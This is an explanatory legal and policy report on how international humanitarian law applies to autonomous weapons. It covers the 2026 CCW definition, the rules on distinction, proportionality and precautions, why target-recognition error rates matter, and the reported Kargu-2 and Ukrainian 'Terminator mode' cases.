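# Human Oversight and Fail-Safe Requirements for Autonomous Weapons under International Humanitarian Law

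## What counts as an autonomous weapon and what the law of war asks of an attacker

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. It entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against clearly military objects in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning and better sensors to enable these systems to attack more kinds of target in more kinds of place.

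International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It has no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, but its general rules cover them. Even Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, accepts that existing law applies in full. Its delegate said so in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It is harder to determine what people must do to obey that law when a machine picks the target.

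States have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) adopted elements of a possible instrument (the "2026 elements"), which open with a definition.

### The 2026 definition

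Paragraph 25 of the group's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons and ...". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Engaging a target means attacking it. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and analyses the paragraph.

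Before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood this wording. According to the United Nations machine transcript of the session, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of attack. The system's design purpose and primary function do not matter; the group considered proposals based on those criteria but did not adopt them. A gun sold as a missile defence therefore falls within the definition if it can also find and shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself. A weapon that its owner uses only to destroy equipment probably falls within it too. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, said so, and the chair's reading of "capable" implies the same.

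In den Bosch also explained a phrase in the definition that excludes many guided missiles already in service. A system falls outside the definition when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target or a "specific group of targets". His example was a particular formation that they have identified. If they have determined only a category of target, and the system selects which members of it to attack, the system falls within the definition. A commander who locates six tanks in a wood and sends missiles after those six is attacking a specific group, but a weapon sent to destroy any tank it finds in the next valley is an autonomous weapon. The chair proposed the word "specific" late, on 31 August 2026, and Nigeria's delegate supported it in the debate, which is recorded in a United Nations transcript.

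United States policy makes a similar distinction. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) places "fire and forget" missiles in that class when a human has identified their target. The directive covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, as the text annotated by Paul Scharre (2023) shows.

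The group disagreed for years over the three verbs and whether to join them with "and" or "or". In 2019 it wrote of "identification, selection or engagement". A draft of November 2024 had "identify and/or select, and engage", and the draft of May 2025 dropped "identify". The word returned after the September 2025 session. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegations at that session worked through a revised definition and then new wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of war. States that favoured "and" did not want to regulate weapons that they already use lawfully. Their opponents feared that if a system had to perform all three functions by itself to meet the definition, having a person approve each proposed target without scrutiny might be enough to exclude it.

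"And" prevailed, but Sari thinks the connector matters less than either side supposed, because people always do part of the identifying and selecting, for instance when they decide which sensor readings the weapon will treat as a target (its target profile). Delegates have also used "identify" in at least five senses, ranging from a sensor detecting something to a legal judgement that the thing is a military objective. A weapon that matches a shape to a stored profile has done more than detect it but has not made the legal judgement, and a definition that uses "identify" for both the matching and the judgement can hide the difference.

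Sari's sharper objection, in EJIL: Talk!, concerns the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that equipment counted as part of an autonomous weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted phrase is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may process the data, and a launcher somewhere else may fire, and these roles can change with each attack. The test is capability, so a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply data for such an attack. States might then have to put the sensor through the legal review required for new weapons.

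In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids terms that delegations understood differently. His statement is useful evidence of what the drafters intended, but it does not show where a changing network begins and ends. Sari, who does not think a wide definition is necessarily a flaw, seems right that any future negotiators will face this problem again.

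### Sorting familiar systems

Paragraph 25 does not classify weapons by name. Applying its test to some familiar systems gives roughly this result:

| System | Who picks the individual target | Who starts the attack on it | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The crew, from a video feed | The crew | No |
| Software that recommends targets | An officer, from the software's suggestions | People using a separate weapon | No |
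| Missile that homes on one chosen radar | The operator, before launch | The operator, by launching | No |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | The gun, among approaching objects that meet its criteria | The gun | Yes, on the chair's reading |
| Loitering munition that seeks radars | The munition, among signals in its search area | The munition | Yes |

The drone in the table is not an autonomous weapon because its crew choose what to hit, even if they sit on another continent. Recommendation software is not one either, because it applies no force. Sari gives the examples of Project Maven, the American programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery, and Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-checks intelligence to suggest targets. At least one human decision comes between such software's output and any strike, though in some uses the officer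 does little more than confirm.

Whether the defence gun counts as autonomous is disputed. In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that Phalanx detects targets within parameters its controller has set, but does not select them by its own reasoning. That argument is hard to reconcile with the 2026 wording, under which a machine that chooses targets within a class is autonomous even if humans defined the class.

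The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, fits the definition most clearly. Its operators launch it into an area they have chosen, where it searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without human confirmation. An anti-radar missile fired at one known site uses similar sensing, but its operator has already chosen the target. Sari notes that such a missile starts to fall into the Harpy's category if the operator widens the settings so that it can lock on to any radar of a given type within a search area. The same missile can therefore count as autonomous or not, depending on how its user sets up the attack.

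None of these weapons runs the whole process by which a headquarters finds, studies, approves and ranks targets. People most often cite the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as a weapon that does. A UN panel attributed a "fire, forget and find" capability to it after its reported use in Libya in 2020. Sari argues that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the munition developed and validated targets on board. For now, the realistic autonomous weapon is one that searches for members of a class of targets that people chose.

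### The rules an attacker must follow

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states concluded in 1977 for international armed conflicts.

Its basic rule is distinction, the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52). An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Some objects, such as tanks and military radars, are military objectives by nature. Others qualify only while in military use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The law allows an attack on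 the bus only while it is carrying soldiers, although it looks the same afterwards.

An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if it is disproportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The Protocol gives no formula for this comparison, and the attacker has to estimate both the harm and the advantage beforehand. Both depend on circumstances, so the same target can require different answers. The expected harm is greater when a tank is beside a full clinic than when it is on an empty road, and the advantage of destroying it is smaller if its loss would no longer affect the battle.

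Article 57 sets out the precautions in attack that put these prohibitions into practice. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack that would break the proportionality rule. If it becomes apparent during an attack that the target is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations.

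Combatants are also protected. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture, provided that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The rule applies if the attacker recognises that the person is hors de combat or should have recognised it in the circumstances. Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors. A soldier can change from a lawful target to a protected person in a second by dropping a rifle and raising both hands. That is one reason the ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

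The Protocol also requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian (Article 50(1)) and to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use (Article 52(3)).

These rules are supplemented by the Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Its modern form, in Article 1(2), provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS repeated it almost word for word. Lawyers disagree about how much legal effect the clause has on its own. On a modest reading, it means only that conduct isn't lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons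 argue that it also makes widespread public revulsion at machines killing people legally relevant. States showed little support for this broader reading in September 2026, when, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report cut its reference to ethical considerations.

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as legally binding, still binds non-parties to the Protocol's core rules on distinction, proportionality, the main precautions (including target verification) and the protection of people hors de combat. These customary rules also apply in civil wars. The details are more disputed. For instance,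 the Pentagon long denied in its law of war manual that custom includes a presumption of civilian status, until it revised the manual in July 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Türkiye similarly qualified its position on the 2026 elements. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the group that sentences containing "must" reflect only each state's existing obligations, and that joining the consensus did not mean accepting them as customary law. Two states may therefore have somewhat different obligations under the same paragraph.

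### Verifying a target that nobody has seen yet

All these duties fall on people. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS says that the law places obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Yet an operator who activates a weapon like the Harpy knows only the class of target and the search area. Nobody knows at that point which radar the weapon will hit, when it will strike, or who will be standing next to the radar.

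Sari examines how this affects the duty of verification in Article 57. Verifying a target involves gathering information, judging how reliable it is, classifying the object in law, and establishing which particular object the attack will strike. A planner can do much of this in advance, such as determining that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives. But that does not establish whether the object the sensor has detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. On Sari's reading, the article is concerned with exactly that determination, so an operator cannot fully discharge the duty at the moment of activation.

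The case law supports this reading. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place, and required a case-by-case distinction between civilian and military. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, trial judges at the same tribunal did not accept that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

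According to Sari, the ICRC holds that operators must finish verifying targets before launch and that no one may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. Together with a duty that applies to each individual object, this view leaves little room for a weapon that chooses targets within a class. Defenders of such weapons can answer that Article 57 requires only what is feasible, and that artillery crews also fire at places that may change before the shell lands. That comparison is fair for a gun that reacts within seconds, but it weakens as the weapon's search lengthens to hours. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whom Sari cites, consider it an open question how long an assessment made before activation stays valid.

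The same problem affects proportionality, since nobody can weigh the harm around a target against its military value before knowing which target it is. It also affects the duty to cancel an attack. If the radar crew walks out with a white flag an hour after launch, the attacker must still stop once the surrender becomes apparent, but may have nothing there to observe the flag except a munition that searches for radar signals.

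## How a weapon recognises a target, and when it mistakes a civilian for one

A munition that searches for radar signals cannot react to a white flag, because none of its sensors can detect one. Every autonomous weapon has a similar limit. Its designers define its targets by a few physical quantities that it measures, and nothing else affects what it attacks.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists heat, light, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals among the quantities that a weapon's sensors usually measure. A target profile combines some of these into a general description of a type of target, such as the infrared signature of one kind of armoured vehicle. Profiles can be very simple. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and a pressure mine's profile is just a weight above a certain value. At the other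 extreme, engineers train a program on thousands of labelled images. The program learns its own way of telling a tank from a tractor, and nobody can fully describe the resulting profile in words.

### From sensor reading to attack

Recognition starts with a sensor reading, and every later step depends on the quality of that reading. Fog and smoke hide objects from a camera. A thermal camera loses contrast when a parked lorry is as warm as the road beneath it. A distant vehicle may cover only a few pixels. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that developers raised the range at which drones used in the war recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. The range is up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, so combat conditions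 can halve it.

The software then has to separate possible objects from the background (detection). It can miss a vehicle partly hidden by trees, or pick out a shape in rubble where there is no vehicle.

The software then classifies the detected object by comparing it with the target profile and scoring the match. Many errors at this step come from the training data, because a program can learn only the differences that its examples contain. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine. All of this footage comes from one war, and if it contains few of the pick-ups, buses and farm machines common in the Sahel, for example, a model trained on it may assign them to whichever familiar class they most resemble.

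Image recognition can also fail in ways that a person would not expect. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints a 2021 article from The Verge in which Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, called the image recognition of the time "highly brittle" and cited a study in which changing a single pixel changed the result. Kallenborn pointed out that a radar-seeking munition will not target a child walking down a street, because the child does not carry a powerful radar, but an image classifier might label the child a soldier. Image recognition has improved since 2021, but a radar signal still separates military from civilian things far more sharply than a human outline does.

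An enemy will try to cause errors. Decoys draw fire away from real targets, which mostly wastes ammunition unless the decoys are near civilians. Disguising a military vehicle as a civilian one is more dangerous for bystanders, because the attacker may respond by widening the target profile until it covers real civilian vehicles. Software can detect certain decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, according to CSIS, though it constantly needs new battlefield data as the enemy adapts. The ICRC also lists hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons as hazards, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

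The weapon attacks only if the score exceeds a confidence threshold that people have set. A higher threshold reduces attacks on things that are not targets, but it also makes the weapon miss more real ones. A score of 0.95 does not guarantee that 95 out of 100 objects with that score are real targets, least of all in surroundings that the training data did not cover.

A weapon can classify its target correctly and still hit something else. Combat footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the incident as one of several reported glitches in the Lancet's lock-on mode. In a residential street, the same fault could send the warhead into a house.

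A weapon may also work as its designers intended and still hit something the law protects. If the target profile describes a lorry with a canvas cover, every such lorry is a correct match, including a civilian one carrying vegetables. Somebody has to notice that the profile does not correspond to a military objective, because better sensors and more training do not correct this fault.

### How a small error rate can make most targets civilian

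Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. The detection rate is the share of real targets that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. These rates are not enough to calculate the probability that a flagged object is a real target, which also depends on how many civilians are present.

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass through a weapon's search area, 10 of them military and 990 civilian. The weapon detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. On average, it flags 9.5 military vehicles and 19.8 civilian ones. If it attacked all 29.3 vehicles it flagged, about two thirds of those attacked would be civilian.

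In general, with M military and C civilian vehicles, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the share of flags that are correct is dM / (dM + fC). In the example, for the 9.5 correct flags to make up 95% of all flags, there can be only 10 flags in total, of which 0.5 on average are false. With 990 civilian vehicles, this requires a false alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one civilian vehicle in roughly 2,000. That is about one fortieth of the original 2% rate.

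The table varies the same invented case.

| Traffic | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military, 990 civilian | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 10 military, 990 civilian, higher threshold | 70% | 0.2% | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| 10 military, 990 civilian, much better classifier | 95% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
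| 10 military, 10 civilian | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |

Raising the threshold helps a good deal in the second row, but the weapon then misses three in ten military vehicles, which a commander under attack may not accept. In the last row, the software is unchanged but the civilians have left, so the weapon's identifications go from mostly wrong to almost always right. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore of little use in judging whether an attack would be lawful without an estimate of the mix of military and civilian traffic.

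The averages also don't show whether the errors follow a pattern. The 20 false alarms might all be one model of flatbed lorry that resembles a rocket launcher from above. If a town's water company used that model, it would lose every one of those lorries, and checking again with the same software would repeat the mistake.

The law does not state what share of a weapon's flags must be right. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok* uses a standard from the British military manual, which requires a weapon to have at least a reasonable probability of striking the intended target. Whether a weapon meets this standard depends as much on conditions as on the weapon itself, so a missile may meet it by day and fail at night. A weapon that was right 32% of the time would be very hard to defend. Lawyers could disagree about one that was right 95% of the time, and much would depend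 on what the other 5% of its flags turned out to be.

Published battlefield figures do not show which row of the table is realistic. The recognition ranges from CSIS measure distance. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the hit rate of small drones steered by video rose from 10–20% to 70–80% with autonomous navigation, but this rate measures how often a drone reaches the thing somebody aimed it at. Calculating a false alarm rate would require counting the civilian vehicles that the software examined and how many of them it flagged. Such data is hard to collect on a front line with almost no civilian traffic, so the best-documented use of these systems may teach little about how they would perform in a town.

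### Why people are harder to recognise than vehicles

A tank's appearance stays the same, but a person's protection under the law depends on who they are, what they are doing and sometimes why. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. Attacking the thief is unlawful if they want to sell the weapons for personal gain. If they are taking the weapons to help the enemy, they are directly participating in hostilities and are a lawful target for as long as that participation lasts. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Human guards may also get this wrong, as the ICRC acknowledges, but they can shout a question or draw on what they know about the neighbourhood.

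Uniforms make combatants easier to recognise in a war between regular armies, but they do not show whether the wearer can still fight. States have no agreed gesture of surrender. France and Belgium regard the white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A soldier bending to lay down a rifle may produce nearly the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie still or wave their arms in pain. Some crawl towards the enemy's lines to reach the nearest medic, and a motion sensor could register this as an advance.

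A classifier could identify soldiers perfectly and still select protected people, because it would also need to exclude soldiers who are hors de combat. Much of the evidence for that status lies in the situation around the body that the sensor detects. A program trained to recognise raised hands would probably spare some people, but the ICRC objects that there is no complete list of the signals that show a person is protected.

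The same weakness could lead to a breach of Article 40, which prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks an army may, depending on the circumstances, break this rule if it releases many weapons that attack people and cannot recognise a clear surrender or an unconscious casualty. The risk is greatest with swarms, because they can be expected to strike many soldiers who have already surrendered or can no longer fight. Sari raises the same question and observes that such a deployment could be unlawful even if nobody tried to surrender.

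Errors in recognising people also affect some groups more than others. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, argues that developers can reduce algorithmic bias but cannot eliminate it. For example, a model might mislabel men in one style of dress more often than other men because its training images mostly showed men dressed that way carrying guns. The campaign considers this a main reason to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, since the harm would fall on groups that already face discrimination.

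### The case for excluding human targets and most objects

Because of these difficulties, the ICRC wants states to adopt two limits in a treaty. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a precedent in the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which their victims set off. States adopted that ban after long experience of the mines killing civilians, whereas the ICRC wants the new rule in place before these weapons spread. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC also warned that the weapons might be used beyond the battlefield if police forces, armed groups or criminals acquired them. Human rights law allows police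 to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

A munition that destroys a tank usually kills the crew. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover such a munition, because its target profile represents the tank.

The argument for the second limit is that the legal status of some objects changes quickly. When users activate a weapon, they can predict fairly safely that warships, fighter jets and military radars will still be military objectives when it strikes. They can't predict this for a hotel that is housing troops this week, or a bridge that is a target only because enemy forces are about to cross it. Objects that are military by nature also tend to look different from civilian ones. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of a particular military submarine, which is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, with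 one meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

The ICRC says only that this limit lowers the risk. A tank is not a lawful target in every situation, for instance when its crew has climbed out to surrender and destroying it would bring no military advantage. The limit would also make autonomous weapons less useful militarily, because they could not attack the ordinary pick-ups and vans that many armies and most armed groups use to move around. Earlier drafts of the 2026 elements contained the limit, but the draft that states received before their final session did not, and the ICRC asked them to put it back.

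Defenders of wider use reply that the ICRC compares machines with an ideal soldier. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out this argument in a 2013 report that Rešlová reprints in part. On this view, machines should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, whose conduct Heyns said is "not always a very high standard". A frightened soldier at a checkpoint has a second or two to judge an approaching car and may die if the guess is wrong, while a drone with a thermal camera can wait because losing it costs only money. CSIS likewise lists relief from fatigue, stress and uneven skill among the benefits of recognition software.

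This reply is persuasive about errors in seeing, since cameras can show a vehicle at night or through thin smoke that a soldier would miss. Fewer such errors would mean fewer civilian deaths. The reply is much weaker about errors in interpretation, because sharper images would not reveal the motive of the thief at the military base.

Another reply is that many battlefields hold few civilians. Large stretches of the front between Russian and Ukrainian forces are practically empty of them. Sari argues that if operators have made sure of this before launch, the drone does not need to tell combatants from civilians, because the operators have already done so. The last row of the vehicle table shows how much difference that makes. The journalist Craig Smith similarly argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that a commander who can assume everyone moving in an area is hostile finds it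 easier to justify letting machines choose targets there than in a city.

Most of the ICRC's argument about civilians no longer applies in an area they have left, but its argument about soldiers who are out of the fight still does. Such soldiers may even make up a higher share of the people there, since everyone left is a combatant and many of them get wounded. Sari also sees a remaining problem with property, because houses are still civilian objects after their owners have fled, and someone has to weigh the damage to them.

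Article 41 forbids making a wounded soldier the object of attack. A weapon whose target profile is a human body comes much closer to doing this than artillery does, because it selects the soldier individually. Artillery also kills wounded soldiers whom the gunners never see, but the gunners aim at a position.

### What autonomous weapons have done in combat

Autonomous weapons have long been used against military objects, but it is much less certain whether one has ever chosen a person as its target and killed them. Most of the discussion focuses on two cases, one from Libya and one from Ukraine.

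The Libyan case rests on a few sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. In spring 2020, the Tripoli government's forces drove back commander Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

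The panel does not state in this passage that a Kargu-2 attacked a person without an operator's involvement, though news outlets reported the incident as perhaps the first time that robots had hunted people by themselves. The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and the remark about the data link describes what the munition could do. The Verge applied the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's troops, but in the original it follows a mention of their Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to describe those.

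Experts drew different conclusions. In the article that Rešlová reprints, Kallenborn thought that the panel "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 lends itself to autonomous use, but that outsiders did not know whether its users had used it that way. Forces also used long-range missiles and howitzers in the same fighting, which makes it even harder to attribute any death to a particular weapon. The manufacturer, STM, has made conflicting statements. It had advertised machine-learning algorithms for use against targets including a "vehicle, person etc.", but Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denied having that capability after the panel's account appeared.

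Elsewhere the UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed the Kargu-2 only as a "loitering munition". The same table lists a radar-seeking Harpy, which the panel identified from pictures of wreckage with more than 80% confidence. An autonomous weapon may therefore have been used in Libya after all, but one of an older type that attacks radars, and its use attracted hardly any attention.

The Ukrainian case became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of a Ukrainian drone company, who had spoken at a Ukrainian embassy press event in London. Kokhanovskyy said that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what the company calls "Terminator mode". The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. They searched a defined zone and attacked what their software recognised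 as targets. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), people later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If this is accurate, it is a clear case of machines selecting people and killing them. Unlike the Libyan report, this account comes from someone who says the autonomous use was deliberate, but he is the only source and he sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. Sari finds parts of the story odd, since testing a weapon without recording how it performs makes little sense, and harmless payloads could have demonstrated the navigation and targeting just as well. The later inspection could not show what the soldiers were doing when the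 drones attacked, so nobody can say whether any of them was already wounded or trying to surrender.

Ukraine's official rules are not entirely clear either. Small Wars Journal writes that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage, and reports that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. The narrower ban is more plausible, because Ukraine's defence ministry openly tests and buys AI guidance for that stage.

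In September 2026, Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, and the ministry tested AI-guided drones from seven manufacturers against moving ground targets. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away, and complete the attack without further steering by the pilot, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026). Six of the seven manufacturers passed and were recommended for purchase. Brave1 said that successful hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry wants such trials to speed up its purchases of the best systems, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026).

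These drones home on a target that a person has chosen, so they fall outside the 2026 definition when their crews use them in this way. The operator decides whether to activate the autonomous mode and can look at the vehicle first. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in about 18 seconds, so the scene has little time to change after the operator decides. The main recognition risk is the fault seen in the Lancet, where the lock slips from the chosen object to something else after the pilot has handed over control. A pass in the trials is evidence that the software can track and hit a target, but not that it can tell an army lorry from a civilian one, since the operator had already made that distinction.

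Some systems fall between homing and autonomous selection. The Decoder describes software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer that links a reconnaissance drone with two drones carrying explosives. A person marks the area and authorises the attack, and the drones then determine which of them will strike and when. As with the anti-radar missile, the classification depends on how the operator uses the system. It is closer to homing if the operator marks a Russian position already identified as the target, and closer to autonomous selection if the operator marks a wood in which the drones attack any soldiers they find.

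*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target using a map drawn by a person. If the map only marked where the drone could search, the drone itself selected the target, as a Harpy does within its search area.

According to a CSIS report cited by The Decoder, humans still make all attack decisions in Ukraine, and full autonomy does not yet exist on the battlefield. That is compatible with a single secret test in 2024, and it fits the way Ukraine has publicly developed its guidance systems. But outsiders would have trouble detecting an exception. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link leaves few operator logs or video recordings, and Kallenborn says that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks "exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

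## The arguments for and against requiring human control

A munition that selects its own target does the same damage as one steered by an operator. People who want the law to require human control therefore have to explain what is wrong with a strike in which no person chose the target, even if the target is lawful. Some of their arguments depend on what machines cannot yet do, while others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

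### Judging an attack in advance

One argument starts from the rules on proportionality and precautions:

- The law requires an attacker to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and to take feasible precautions, in the circumstances of the particular attack.
- Those circumstances keep changing, and nobody can reduce the weighing to a formula beforehand.
- An autonomous weapon can apply only criteria that people set, or that its software learned, before the attack.
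- Therefore a person has to make the assessment for each attack.

Christof Heyns defended the second premise in the 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Lawyers interpret the proportionality rule using concepts such as common sense, good faith and the "reasonable military commander", and Heyns left open whether programmers could ever turn these into code. The answer probably varies with the task. Heyns thought that a weapon that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might meet the legal standard, but that one that must distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

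Defenders of autonomy can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because commanders already make this assessment in advance. A ship's crew that fires a cruise missile at a building an hour's flight away judges the likely harm before launch and may have no way to revise that judgement. Soldiers who lay anti-vehicle mines make one assessment to cover every vehicle that may pass in the following weeks. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect when deciding to attack, and the law does not require anyone to observe the strike itself.

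A crew that fires a missile at a building knows which building it will hit and is uncertain only about who will be inside when it arrives. When a machine picks the target, its operators are also uncertain about which object will be hit, and therefore about its surroundings and military value.

Suppose a munition will attack one of five identical radars and is equally likely to hit any of them. Four stand in open fields, and the fifth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill 20 patients. The expected harm is 20 / 5 = 4 deaths, which a commander might accept to destroy an important radar. The same commander might refuse to shell the radar beside the clinic. The average makes the launch look acceptable, although it may lead to a strike that nobody would have approved by itself.

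Whether the law permits this averaging depends on what counts as the attack. If the attack is the launch, four deaths is the relevant figure. If each strike is an attack, the commander must be satisfied about each of the five radars. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" (Article 49), which fits either reading. The second reading agrees better with the case-by-case distinction that the Yugoslavia tribunal required in *Dragomir Milošević*. Under that reading, a commander can still judge the strikes in advance, but only if they know enough about every place the munition might strike to keep it away from the clinic. That is realistic for a small area and a short search, but much less so for a large district searched over many hours.

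The comparison with mines also supports both sides. States let soldiers lay anti-vehicle mines, so the law allows a judgement made weeks ahead about unknown targets. But states also added special rules for mines to the general ones, which is a precedent for doing the same with autonomous weapons. A CCW protocol obliges armies to record their minefields, and most states later banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

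### Whether existing law already requires a human decision

Some critics go further and argue that the law of war has always required a human decision. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues that this requirement is implicit in the rules on distinction and proportionality. He contrasts these rules, which must be interpreted, with the rules of chess, which a computer can apply without interpretation. For example, the ICRC's guidance on when a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities sets three tests. The act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to help one side against the other. Each test requires an understanding of causes, intentions and the wider situation.

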